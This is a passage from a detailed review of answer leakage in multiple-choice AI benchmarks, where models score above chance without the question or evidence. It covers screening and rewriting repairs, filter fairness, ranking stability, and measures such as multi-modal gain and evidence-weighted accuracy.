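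This limits shortcuts without eliminating them. A model that can always spot the key by its style will still find it in the three quarters of questions where the key remains, and it might learn to choose "None of the above" when no option has the right style.

Elhady and colleagues mainly wanted to make old benchmarks harder. They applied the method to seven benchmarks, and the average score of 18 models fell by about 12 points, from 70.8% to 58.5%. In a separate test on versions of MMLU, the average score fell by about five points whether or not the models reasoned before answering. Two small models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost only 2 to 2.5 points when they reasoned.

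The method also works only on questions with one defensible answer. If a question asks for the *best* treatment and the builder removes it, the second-best treatment becomes the right answer and "None of the above" is wrong. Elhady and colleagues trained a classifier to find such questions and left them unchanged. About 20% of MMLU questions fall into this group, so any leaks in them remain.

Raman and colleagues measured the effect on leaks more directly by showing models only the options, without the questions. With ordinary options, reasoning models scored 12.6 points higher than other models. With "none of the above" among the options, their lead shrank to 5.3 points. But part of the drop came from reasoning models choosing "none of the above" 56% of the time, when it was correct only 25% of the time. In their written reasoning, they often treated the item as a trick question.

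Models that can see the question can still choose a wrong option when the correct answer is "None of the above". Liu and colleagues replaced the correct option with "None of the above" in MMMU questions and examined those that a model had previously answered correctly and now got wrong. For the four models they analysed, the written reasoning contradicted the final choice in 47% to 64% of these cases. Often the model had worked out the right answer, failed to find it among the options, and picked a wrong one anyway. A model can therefore score lower on this format because it tends not to reject every option, even when it has worked out the answer.

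## Whether a repaired benchmark stays clean and still tests the same thing

Pairs, written answers and "none of the above" all change what a model has to do. Benchmark builders who want to keep ordinary multiple-choice questions have to delete or rewrite the leaky ones. After either repair, a newer model may find leaks that the builder's tests missed. The repaired questions may also be harder or have new faults, in which case a lower score is weak evidence that the leak is gone.

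### A screened exam and a stronger model

Ovcharov's study of the exam for judges in Ukraine is the most detailed test of how long a repair lasts. The commission that selects the country's judges publishes every question in its written test for appeal court candidates, along with the official answers. Ovcharov extracted 11,990 four-option questions from the 2024 edition.

One item asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The correct answer is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and one distractor is "various everyday transactions", which isn't a phrase lawyers use. Someone who knows the civil code can recognise the correct answer as real law without seeing the question.

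Simple cues help less. Always choosing the option with the most words scores 30.1%. Ovcharov also searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian laws for each option's opening words. In 19.6% of items, the search found exactly one of the four options, and that option was the key about two thirds of the time. Ovcharov concludes from this method's score of 12.8% that quotation from the law doesn't explain the leak, but that score counts every other item as wrong. Guessing on those items would have raised it to about 33%, not far below Claude Haiku 4.5's blind score of 38.3%. Better evidence against quotation is that neither Haiku nor Sonnet 4.6 did clearly better on items whose key came word for word from a law.

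Haiku's successes were concentrated in certain items. It chose the correct answer in all eight option orders for 1,419 items, where fewer than one such item would be expected by chance, and never chose it for 3,517. This suggests that a benchmark builder could remove most of the leak by deleting a minority of items. Ovcharov dropped the items Haiku had answered correctly in five or more orders and kept 8,128. Haiku then scored 20.4% on the kept items with the questions hidden, below the 25% expected by chance.

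GPT-5.6, which was not used in the screening, scored 51.5% on the same items. The table shows the blind scores of ten models and how far each exceeds the score the model would get just from its tendency to favor certain answer positions.

| Model | Blind score | Expected from habit | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
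| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 24.3% | +3.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.7% | 25.1% | +1.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 25.3% | 23.7% | +1.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 0.0 |
| Nova Pro | 23.2% | 24.6% | −1.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the screening model) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

Nine other models were within 1.5 points of their habit. The models with large excesses come from three companies, so the failure isn't specific to one vendor. After the usual correction for lucky guesses, GPT-5.6's score suggests that about 35% of the kept items still give away their answers to it.

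The screen did work for weaker models. On a sample of the rejected items, most models scored between 52% and 79% without the questions, so the leaks Haiku found also helped other models. Combining the scores on kept and rejected items gives a rough blind score for the whole exam. Nova Pro would have scored about 37%, and the screen lowered that to chance. GPT-5.6 would have scored about 60%, and deleting a third of the exam lowered that by only nine points.

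Ovcharov conjectures that blind scores, which models get without seeing the questions, will keep rising as models improve, and that screening a benchmark with today's models therefore won't stop later ones from guessing the answers. Across eleven of the models, those that scored higher with the questions also tended to score higher without them, but two models account for most of that correlation.

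### Whether the models remembered the exam

The exam had been public since July 2024, so newer models may have been trained on it. Ovcharov ran a check with hidden distractors and found no sign that memory explained the blind scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4.

Ovcharov also tested GPT-4o, whose training data reportedly ends in October 2023, before the exam came out. Its excess was only 1.2 points, which could mean that the newer models relied on memory or that GPT-4o knew less law. In a third check, the models had to state the correct answer after seeing the question without its options. Success on this check was only weakly linked to success in the blind test. The link was clearest for GPT-4o, which suggests that it came from knowledge of the law rather than of the exam.

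Testing a strong model trained only on data from before July 2024 would settle whether memory explains the score, but Ovcharov had no such model. It would be more practical to run the blind test on the commission's next set of questions before it publishes them. If GPT-5.6 still scored about 50%, memory could not be the reason.

The study covers one exam and one screening model. No people took the blind test, so we don't know whether Ukrainian lawyers would also find half the answers from the options alone.

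### Screening with several models

Ovcharov advises screening with several models from different vendors, rather than a single small model, and accepting a smaller benchmark. The choice of models probably matters more than their number. With the questions hidden, ten of the first twelve models Ovcharov tested picked the same option as Haiku 42% to 53% of the time, while independent choices would match 25% of the time. A second weak model would therefore find many of the same leaks. GPT-5.6 would find many more, but using it as a second screen would probably cut the exam to about 5,300 items, less than half its original size.

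Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, used five models from different vendors to clean a pool of 23,250 questions from 18 image benchmarks. Each model answered every question eight times without the image. The researchers dropped a question if the average accuracy was above 50%, or above 80% for yes-or-no questions, which removed 40.7% of the pool. But these were smaller, cheaper models, including Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-Mini, and a low average can hide one model's high accuracy. Suppose one model always answers a four-option question correctly and the other four guess at random. The average is then 40%, so the question stays in the pool.

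A stricter rule would drop a question if any one of the models reliably answered it. With Ovcharov's threshold of five hits in eight, five models guessing independently would flag about 13% of clean questions, compared with 2.7% for one model. Losing that many is acceptable when questions are plentiful. But even this rule can find only the leaks that the models used for screening can exploit. MMMU-Pro was screened with text-only models, but newer models still score well above chance on it without the images.

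Rewriting may last longer, though the evidence is thin. When Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on the rewritten MicroVQA without its images, none did better than the older models that Burgess and colleagues had tested. The prompts were different, and the rewritten benchmark had never been clean. Still, these much stronger models did not find more leaks in it, whereas GPT-5.6 did find more in the judges' exam.

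A fair comparison would repair the same pool of leaky questions once by deletion and once by rewriting, using only models released before a certain date. Researchers could then run blind tests on both versions with every major model released since. If blind scores rose more slowly from one release to the next on the rewritten version, that would be a strong reason to do the extra work of rewriting.

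### Replacing the options in the judges' exam

Ovcharov also tried to repair 197 items by replacing their distractors with correct answers to other questions in the same area of law, matched to the key in type and length. Sonnet 4.6's blind score fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, while its score when shown the questions fell only from 79.2% to 74.6%.

Ovcharov considers the new set as exploitable as the old one because 16.8% is so far below chance. This overstates the problem, at least for a simple strategy, since ruling out Sonnet's choice and guessing among the other three options would score only 27.7%.

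A model that learned why Sonnet goes wrong could do better. When Ovcharov chose distractors for their similarity to the question, they resembled one another and left the key as the odd one out. Choosing them for their similarity to the key produced the opposite cue. A researcher could measure this risk by removing the questions from the new items, training a model on some of them, and testing it on the rest. In the driving-video study, borrowed answers passed a test of this kind almost perfectly, but every question in that study had the same form.

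Having Sonnet write the distractors was no improvement either, since it found the key at least as often as with the original ones.

LEXam, whose options only point to numbered statements in the stem, was the only exam that didn't leak. Sonnet and GPT-5.6 did no better than chance on it when the questions were hidden, but scored 64.2% and 80.8% when they could see them. No option in LEXam is longer than 33 characters, while half the options in the Ukrainian exam have 42 or more. Ovcharov concludes that the format of the options, rather than the subject, determines whether an exam can leak this way.

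A builder could convert the Ukrainian items to this format by moving the four legal statements into the stem. The options-only score would then fall to chance, because the options would contain only numbers. But a model that sees the whole item could still compare the statements and pick the one that sounds like real law, so the lower score wouldn't prove that the cues were gone. To test for remaining cues, the builder could give models the converted items with the statements visible but the question removed. The format wouldn't help with an image benchmark, where the model sees the stem in every blind test.

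### What earlier repairs broke

A repaired benchmark can pass every blind test and still be worse than the original. Balepur and colleagues used their toolkit to compare three repaired benchmarks with the originals: GoldenSwag, which filters HellaSwag; MMLU-Pro, which adds distractors to MMLU; and MMLU-Redux, which corrects MMLU's answer keys and ambiguous questions. The toolkit has language models check whether each item is on the web, whether its options allow a shortcut, and which of 19 rules for teachers writing multiple-choice questions it breaks. These rules require, for example, plausible distractors and exactly one right answer.

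| Benchmark | Items on the web | Items with shortcuts | Average share of rules broken | Average score of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0% | 31% | 42% | 78% |
| GoldenSwag | 0% | 34% | 44% | 84% |
| MMLU | 45% | 12% | 12% | 79% |
| MMLU-Pro | 24% | 12% | 15% | 63% |
| MMLU-Redux | 44% | 13% | 12% | 81% |

Each repair did what its builders intended, but deleting items can make one fault more common while reducing another. In GoldenSwag, the share of items with more than one right answer fell from 18% to 4%, and the share with options of uneven length fell from 52% to 43%. But the share with mismatched grammar between the question and its options rose from 68% to 79%. Filtering doesn't create bad grammar, so it must have removed a larger share of the items without this mismatch than of the items with it.

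In MMLU-Pro, the share of items with an implausible distractor rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with a distractor that is actually correct rose from 10% to 22%. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer marked correct is "zero", but one of the added distractors, "does not change", means the same thing, so models lose points for choosing it.

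These figures could arise even if the added distractors are as good as the old ones. MMLU has three distractors per question and MMLU-Pro usually has nine, so each item has three times as many chances to include a bad one. If MMLU-Pro's distractors were as good as MMLU's, we would expect about 20% of items to have an implausible one and 27% to have a correct one. The repaired benchmark is still worse in this respect, because a second right answer spoils an item whoever wrote it. But this may be a reason for builders to add fewer distractors rather than to avoid using a model to write them.

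Balepur and colleagues also asked three language models to rewrite TruthfulQA items, giving them a list of the writing errors in each. The share of items that broke at least two writing rules fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, depending on the model. Only 26% to 32% of the new versions had no errors, and 56% to 68% had an error that the original didn't have.

This is a poor result for rewriting with a single prompt, but it is weak evidence about a repair loop that retests each version. Some of the new errors may also be false alarms. The best single model matched human verdicts on the writing rules only 82% of the time. If a judge wrongly flagged 3% of faultless questions under each of the 19 rules, and these mistakes were independent, it would flag 44% of faultless questions at least once.

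### Harder for the right reason

Faulty distractors also lower scores, as MMLU-Pro shows, so a lower score on a repaired benchmark doesn't necessarily mean that the repair worked, though builders often take it as a sign that it did.

*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) addresses this with a control that presents image questions in several wordings, including one written directly from the image without using the original text. Smaller open models correctly answered 40% to 69% of the original questions with the images, but only 10% to 16% of the versions written from the images. Guessing from the old wording alone can explain only a small part of this drop, because the same models scored only 5% to 9% on the original questions without the images. Either the new questions are harder for other reasons, or the old wording helped models use the image, for instance by indicating where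 to look.

A better test of a repair would compare the old and new versions of each item, as Pham and colleagues did with flawed and clean medical questions. A researcher could assign versions at random and give half the participants the evidence. If experts with the evidence did equally well on both versions, while people and models without it did worse on the new one, the repair would have removed the leak without changing the task. If the experts' scores also fell, the new wording would be harder or faulty.

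### What happens to model rankings

Many users of a benchmark care more about which model comes first than about the scores. Balepur and colleagues ranked ten models on items from 12 benchmarks, then removed the items with each kind of fault. The order stayed the same when they removed items with shortcuts, and also when they removed items that were on the web. Removing items with two or more writing errors moved some models by one or two places. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. The rank correlation with the full set was 0.927, compared with 0.986 when the same number of items was removed at random, and a statistical test showed that the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

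The top four models scored between 93.7% and 96.1% on the remaining items, so small differences were enough to reorder them. The result doesn't show which ranking is right. Well-written items may cover different subjects from badly written ones, and a model could rise because it is good at those subjects. Correcting the faulty items instead of removing them would keep the subjects the same, making it easier to attribute any change in the ranking to the writing.

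Other studies have found stable rankings. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared models' results on standard questions and on paraphrases, which are harder to answer from memory. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997. Only 3 of 188 model-benchmark pairs showed a model gaining more than others from having seen the questions. The method can't detect a gain that all models share, but such a gain doesn't affect the ranking.

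Yuan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between their original pool and the 31% of questions that survived all their filters, which also removed very easy and faulty questions. Their 27 models ranged from tiny ones that scored 23% on the final set to Gemini 3.1 Pro at 68%. Almost any reasonable set of questions would rank such a wide range of models in a similar order. Leaks are more likely to affect comparisons between models with similar scores, and a high correlation across a mixed group is weak evidence about those comparisons.

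### Filters that penalise one model

A filter can also change a ranking by putting some models at an unfair disadvantage. Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and never miss the same question. If a builder uses the first model as a filter and keeps only the 200 questions it misses, the first model will score 0% on the new benchmark and the second will score 100%, even though both scored 80% on the original.

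Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that removing the questions a filtering model answers correctly rewards researchers for building models that are different rather than better. A new model can score higher just by making different mistakes from the filtering model's, because the questions that would expose its mistakes are gone. Filtering also removes all the questions that test skills the filtering model has mastered, even if those skills are essential to the task. Bowman and Dahl would rather fix the causes of bad questions, for example by having experts add questions where a crowdsourced benchmark has gaps.

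Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They adapted AFLite, an algorithm that removes examples simple classifiers can easily classify, to filter the test questions of four language datasets. They filtered each dataset using embeddings from each of 18 models in turn, then tested all 18 models on every filtered set.

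Stronger filtering models produced harder sets. Most of the models scored 80% to 90% on the full MultiNLI test, but none scored above 45% after one of the strongest models was used to filter it. Guessing would score about 33%. The scores were so close together that the ranking varied a lot depending on which model did the filtering. Nearly every model ranked several places lower on the set it had helped to filter, and none ranked higher.

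The filter also tended to keep questions where human annotators had disagreed on the answer. Some of these are probably hard, but others may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct. Phang and colleagues suggest that combining several different models in the filter might make it fairer, though they expect it would still tend to keep disputed questions.

Their filter is harsher than a blind screen because it had access to the whole item, so it removed questions that a model could answer by reading properly as well as ones that leaked. A blind screen hides the evidence or the question, so it should remove only the ones that leaked. Ovcharov's figures offer a rough check of whether this makes a blind screen fairer. With the questions shown, Haiku, the model that did the screening, scored 80.5% on the rejected items and 57.5% on the kept ones, a difference of 23 points. The median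 difference for the other twelve models in the same test was 17 points, and three of them had a larger difference than Haiku. So the screen made the exam harder for most models, without clearly putting Haiku at a special disadvantage.

To settle the question, a researcher could repeat the experiment by Phang and colleagues with blind screens. Two models from different families would each screen the same pool of questions to produce a version of the benchmark, and both would then answer both versions with the evidence. If each did relatively worse on the version it had screened, the screen would be unfair. Meanwhile, builders can leave the models they screened with out of the ranking, or at least name them. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, removes or rewrites questions that leak and also drops those that are too easy for models. It doesn't name the models used for this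 last step, so readers can't tell whether those models are also ranked.

### Whether balancing hides the subtler patterns

Even a fair filter might remove only the patterns that are easy to find. Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, argue that no dataset is completely free of such patterns, and that balancing leaves the subtler ones, which are harder to study. They propose making the patterns stronger in the training data and testing models only on exceptions to them.

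A language model grouped similar items together to find exceptions. For example, if most items in a group have the label "entailment", the few with another label are exceptions. The exceptions were removed from the training set, and everything else was removed from the test set. The table gives results for RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019. The task in QQP is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, and the other three datasets test natural language inference.

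| Dataset | Full training set, ordinary test | Full training set, exceptions only | Training without exceptions, exceptions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 90.4% | 71.9% | 50.5% |
| QQP | 92.0% | 73.5% | 31.3% |
| WANLI | 76.2% | 60.2% | 25.8% |
| ANLI | 55.4% | 44.3% | 12.3% |

Removing the same number of training items at random had little effect, so the smaller training set doesn't explain the fall in the last column. Some of the exceptions may have wrong labels. That would lower scores in both of the last two columns, but it can't explain most of the difference between them.

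WANLI and ANLI were designed to limit such patterns. For ANLI, people wrote examples to fool a model. RoBERTa-large still did far worse on exceptions to these patterns when it had seen none in training, which supports the claim that careful collection leaves patterns behind. Returning 20% of the exceptions to the training data closed about half of the gap, but adding more helped much less.

The method needs a training set, which many current benchmarks don't have, and a large test set. The exceptions, where the usual cue points to a wrong answer, made up only 13% to 21% of the original test questions. At the same rate, a benchmark of 1,000 items would shrink to between 130 and 210. A builder can still use part of the method by keeping the leaky items, marking the exceptions, and reporting the score on them separately.

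Balancing may still be useful. After Namjoo and colleagues pruned TruthfulQA, fewer of the classifiers trained on it were misled by answers with reversed cues. But the pruning had targeted those cues, and Reif and Schwartz are concerned about the ones nobody has listed. An experiment could test whether balancing also reduces reliance on untargeted cues. Researchers would balance a dataset for some known cues but ignore another, such as words shared between the question and the correct answer. They would train one model on the balanced set and one on an equally large sample of the original, then test both on new items in which the ignored cue points to a wrong option. If the model trained on the balanced set relied on that cue at least as much as the other model, balancing would have removed only the patterns its designers had targeted.

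## Whether answering without the evidence is always a fault

Deleting, rewriting and reformatting all start from a list of questions that a model answered without the evidence. Researchers disagree about whether all these questions are faulty. Some hold that a question is faulty if a model can answer it without the evidence. Others would keep the questions that a model answers from sound knowledge or good reasoning, and report how much the evidence helps.

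### When true knowledge is a shortcut

Brown and colleagues count even true knowledge as a shortcut if it lets a model answer a vision test question without the image. In their example, a model that relies on the usual height of a refrigerator would give the same answer for a small one in a hotel room, so its answer is no evidence that it can measure anything in a picture.

Brown and colleagues apply the same rule to questions about whether a lamp or another object is closer to a desk. The answer may usually be "lamp" because people put lamps near desks, or because the benchmark's builder happened to pick rooms where the lamp was closer. They think the second case is worse, since the pattern is useless outside the benchmark, but they count both as shortcuts.

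Zhang and colleagues take the opposite view of medical knowledge, so CleanSlide keeps the 41% of questions that a text-only model answered correctly. A pathologist already knows which findings are common in a given cancer and combines that knowledge with what the slide shows. Deleting those questions would hide the model's prior knowledge instead of measuring it. Some of the 41% were lucky guesses, and after the usual correction for guessing, about 21% of the questions give away their answers to that model.

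A good doctor uses prior knowledge as well as the slide. Suppose 80% of patients with a certain tumour have a certain finding, and an unclear patch on the slide is three times as likely when the finding is absent as when it is present. The odds start at 4 to 1 in favour of the finding, and the patch lowers them to 4 to 3, a probability of 57%. The best answer is still that the finding is present, but someone who went by the slide alone would say it is absent.

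Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows the danger of relying on prior knowledge alone. They asked 17 models about the spread of cancer to lymph nodes, using 129 slides. They gave each model a blank image, the whole slide, or just the region experts had marked. A model that uses the slides should do better with the whole slide than with the blank image, and better still with the marked region. Most of the models gave the same answers in all three conditions. A model that does this can do well on typical patients but will miss unusual ones.

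The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different claims. When a model answers a question from base rates, its answer is poor evidence that it can see, but can be fair evidence that it is good at answering clinical questions. The problem arises when a builder claims that the model can see but reports only one score.

Experts who say that a question needs its evidence may mean only that they couldn't be sure of the answer without it. Pathologists judged about 90% of the questions from older benchmarks unanswerable from the text alone, although the margin of error is wide. But a pathologist who needs the slide to be sure of a tumour's grade can still beat random guessing by choosing the most common grade.

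### Working out the hidden question

Many knowledge tests have no image or passage to withhold, so testers hide the question and show only the options. Balepur and colleagues, who built the BenchMarker toolkit, argue that some ways of answering correctly from the options alone are harmless. In their recycling item, picking the soda can because it is the only drink is a shortcut, but inferring that the question is about recycling and then answering it is much less of a problem.

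BenchMarker tries to tell these apart automatically:

1. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each see the options alone, reason step by step, choose an answer, and then guess what the question was.
2. A language model acting as judge compares the guessed question with the real one and decides whether they mean the same thing.
3. The item counts as having a shortcut if the models find the right answer but guess a different question. The toolkit goes by a majority of the three models.

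Picking the soda can is a sign of a shortcut if the model guesses that the question was "Which can you drink?", but not if it guesses that the question was about recycling.

This distinction matters a great deal for TruthfulQA, where the models found the right answer from the options alone in 83% of items, but BenchMarker flags only 6% as having a shortcut. Across 12 benchmarks, it flags between 4% and 23% of items. When ten models saw the questions too, they averaged 77% on both the flagged items and the rest, so the shortcuts did not visibly raise scores. However, the flagged items may be harder in other ways, which would hide the effect.

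The 6% is probably too low. The models choose an answer first and guess the question afterwards, so a correct guess doesn't show that they used it to find the answer. TruthfulQA's options also make its questions easy to guess. If one option is that you will have seven years of bad luck, the question is obviously about breaking a mirror. A model could pick the odd one out, then guess the question correctly, and BenchMarker would find no shortcut. On the older version of TruthfulQA, the tricks Turner and Kurzeja describe gave the right answer about two thirds of the time without using the question.

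The judge, GPT-5, also makes mistakes. It agreed with human labels on 82% of 271 items, while a judge that never found a shortcut would have agreed on 64%.

### How often models find the real question

An earlier study, *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024), tested several explanations for how models succeed without the question. It gave four open models only the answer options from three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model beat always choosing the most common answer letter, by up to 33 points.

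To test for memory, the researchers gave each model the question with the correct answer in all four slots, so that only a model that remembered the letter could choose correctly. The models hardly ever beat the simple strategy. The researchers also had each model judge every option separately as true or false. On MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so they must have been comparing the options.

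Finally, each model wrote a question to fit the options and then answered it. On the same two benchmarks, the models did about as well as they had with the options alone. They usually did worse when given a random question from the benchmark instead, which suggests that their own questions contained useful information.

The researchers then read the questions behind 50 of Llama 2's correct answers on ARC. In 43 cases, one of the options answered the question Llama 2 had written, and about 18 of those questions (42%) had the same meaning as the original. So the model recovered the hidden question in only about a third of these correct answers. The rest must include lucky guesses and answers based on surface cues.

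Newer models write out their reasoning, which researchers can examine. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*. One of them, GPT-5, answered 55.7% of ARC items without seeing the questions. The researchers also read 180 samples of reasoning from three models and found five strategies.

| Strategy | Example of the reasoning |
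|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | Living things need energy to survive, which is always true |
| Ruling out false options | Spiders don't eat grass |
| Naming a pattern | Three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Guessing the question | It is probably about how to get reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

The researchers consider only the shallow cues a clear problem, and models used these more often when they answered incorrectly. But naming a pattern can also be a shortcut. For example, a model may notice that three of the options are non-renewable resources and pick the fourth because it is the odd one out.

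When the reasoning on ARC included a guess at the question, the guess matched the original in 83% of the cases the model answered correctly and 9% of those it answered incorrectly. Part of this gap is expected, because a model that guesses the right question will usually choose the right answer. The written reasoning may also differ from how the model chose. The researchers planted obvious cues, such as duplicate options, and found that the reasoning mentioned them, but they still treat the reasoning as tentative evidence.

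More reasoning improved scores without the question in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort made little difference. If most successes depended on long chains of inference, the extra reasoning should have helped more.

Reading a model's reasoning can still show a benchmark builder which items to repair. One item asks what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. After the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the bottle.

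This defence of blind answers doesn't carry over to tests of vision. A model that reconstructs a hidden question and answers it has used the knowledge being tested. If the tester hides the video instead, the model has the question but must guess what the video shows. A model that infers that the cook turned down the heat under the pancakes may be reasoning well, but it hasn't seen the video. Ruling out false options is likewise a fair use of knowledge in a science exam but a shortcut in a test of video understanding.

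### Subtracting the blind score

A benchmark builder who keeps questions like these has to show how much of each score depends on the evidence. The simplest measure is *multi-modal gain*, which is a model's score with the images minus its score without them. It comes from *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the MMStar benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-4V gained 43.2 points from the images on SEED, a benchmark of everyday pictures, but only 8.5 points on MMMU, so a high score on MMMU was much weaker evidence that a model could interpret images than a high score on SEED.

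The measure can mislead when a model refuses to answer without an image. The table gives three models' results on MMStar, where random guessing scores 24.6%. The last column shows what the gain would be if the models with blind scores below chance had guessed at random.

| Model | With images | Without | Gain | Gain if it had guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 57.1% | 13.5% | 43.6 | 32.5 |
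| InternVL-Chat-V1.2 | 43.7% | 11.1% | 32.6 | 19.1 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 55.4% | 27.3% | 28.1 | 28.1 |

InternVL has a larger published gain from the images than InternLM, but a smaller one after the adjustment. The very low blind scores probably come from refusals or unreadable answers, which Chen and colleagues also noticed in text-only models. A tester can avoid the problem by requiring an answer or by raising any blind score below chance to chance.

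Chen and colleagues also tried to measure how many test questions a model had memorised while learning to handle images. They took the model's score without the images and subtracted the score of the language model it was built on. On MMMU, Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% without the images and its underlying language model, Mixtral, scored 25.7%, a difference of 17.9 points. But Mixtral scored 35.1% when the researchers first showed it two worked examples, which make refusals and badly formatted answers less common. That reduces the difference to 8.5 points, so about half of the apparent memorisation may have been due to format.

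### Weighting the gain by accuracy

A model with a high blind score has little room to gain from the evidence. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the room that was left, then multiply by the score with the evidence. They call the result *evidence-weighted accuracy*:

EWA = S × max(0, (S − B) / (1 − B))

S is the score with the evidence and B is the score without it. If a model scores 60% with the evidence and 40% without, it gains 20 of a possible 60 points, or one third, so its EWA is 0.60 × 1/3 = 0.20. A model that scores 30% with the evidence and 5% without gains more, 25 points, but its EWA is only 0.08 because it is usually wrong even with the evidence.

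The formula also rewards prior knowledge. A model that scores 80% with the evidence and 70% without it has again gained a third of the possible points, and its EWA is 0.27. That is higher than 0.20, although the evidence added only half as many points. EWA also can't distinguish a model that ignores the evidence from one that the evidence misleads, since both get an EWA of zero. On a separate set of 7,274 slide questions, the model SmartPath-R1 scored 51.2% without the slides and 48.2% with them. Readers therefore also need the scores with and without the evidence.

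### Three test sets in one

Zhang and colleagues also report results on three nested sets of test questions:

- all 28,923 questions
- the 13,717 that three general-purpose models, voting together, got wrong without the slides
- the 2,501 that all seven models in a larger group got wrong without the slides

Testing models on the full set of questions and on two smaller sets keeps every question available while showing how a model does when prior knowledge is less useful. SlideChat, a pathology model, scored 62.0% on the full set, 44.7% on the middle one and 8.8% on the smallest. Another pathology model, WSI-LLaVA, scored 54.0%, 46.6% and 30.8% on the same sets.

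SlideChat's collapse on the smallest set is less damning than it looks, because SlideChat was one of the seven models used to select that set. The selection rule kept only the 2,501 questions that all seven answered wrongly without the slides, so if the slides rarely change SlideChat's answers, it has to score badly on them. The rule also removes many good questions. If no question gave away its answer and the seven models guessed independently among four options, all seven would be wrong on only 13% of the questions, and the rule would discard the rest.

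Taking part in the selection can also make a model look better. Qwen3-VL-8B helped select the middle set, which Zhang and colleagues use to calculate EWA. It scored 3.1% on that set without the slides and 22.1% with them, which is still below the 25% expected from guessing. Yet its EWA of 0.043 was the highest of any previously published model in their comparison. Guessing at random whenever it saw a slide would have raised its EWA to 0.057. Testers should calculate EWA only for models that did not help choose the questions.

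The paper's own model, PairSlide, was not used in the selection. It scored 67.4% on the middle set with the slides and 57.8% without, for an EWA of 0.153. Both its blind score and its EWA were the highest in the comparison, so a model can have a lot of prior knowledge and still make more use of the slides than other models do.

### Measuring what the question adds

In *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, Cho, So and Lee (2026) apply the same idea to individual options in text-only tests. They define *choice sensitivity* as how much a model's prediction depends on the options rather than the question. Their scoring method, Normalized Probability Shift by the Question, compares the probability a model assigns to an option with and without the question.

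Suppose a model gives A a probability of 60% and B 20% when it sees only the options, and 50% and 40% when it also sees the question. Ordinary scoring picks A because it is still more probable. A score based on the shift favours B, because seeing the question made B more likely and A less likely. Cho and colleagues found that their shift-based scores stayed stable when they altered the options, while superficial features could sway ordinary probability scores.

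The method can help show whether a model responds to the question, but it can misrepresent what the model knows. If A is correct, the model was right to prefer it given everything it had seen, yet the shift would count against the model. The method also requires the model's probabilities, which testers can't always get for commercial models.

### What subtraction assumes

Subtracting one score from another makes sense only if a model that can answer a question without the evidence gives the same answer with it. You can't tell from the scores whether it does. The table gives invented results for two models on 100 video questions.

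| Result | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without the video | 40 | 20 |
| Right only with the video | 20 | 40 |
| Right only without the video | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong both times | 40 | 20 |

Both models score 60% with the video and 40% without, so they have the same gain and the same EWA. But the video changed whether the answer was right on 20 questions for the first model and on 60 for the second, though some of these changes will be due to chance. Benchmark builders who already have both sets of answers can publish these four counts without running the models again.

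Even the counts don't show how the model answered the questions in the top row, which it got right both with and without the video. It may have ignored the video, or it may have watched closely and seen what it would have guessed anyway. In the second case, subtracting the blind score gives the model no credit for watching. The blind score also depends on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing, its score fell. A lower blind score makes the gain larger, even if the model uses the images exactly as before.

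The same uncertainty affects the training experiment by Brown and colleagues, in which a video model's score on VSI-Bench rose almost as much without the videos as with them. They conclude that the model learned patterns in the text that helped it with or without the videos. That is the most likely explanation, but the model might also have become better at counting chairs in rooms where "2" was a good guess anyway. Subtracting the score without videos from the score with them would miss that improvement, but a test on rooms with unusual numbers of chairs would reveal it.

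Looking at questions individually can at least show where the evidence matters most. *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (2022) estimated how much a passage reduced a model's uncertainty about each answer. The passage improved people's performance by 71% on the questions with the largest reductions and by 22% on those with the smallest. The reduction in uncertainty therefore helped identify the questions people need the passage for, though it can't show how another model reached its answers.

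A more direct test changes the evidence instead of removing it, as Zhang and colleagues did with their pairs of slides. When PairSlide's answer changed from one slide to the other, it changed in the right direction 65.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This test needs no blind score. A benchmark builder could do the same by pairing pictures of a full-size refrigerator and a small one. A model that has learned the usual height but also uses the picture would change its answer, and there would be no reason to penalise it for having learned the usual height.
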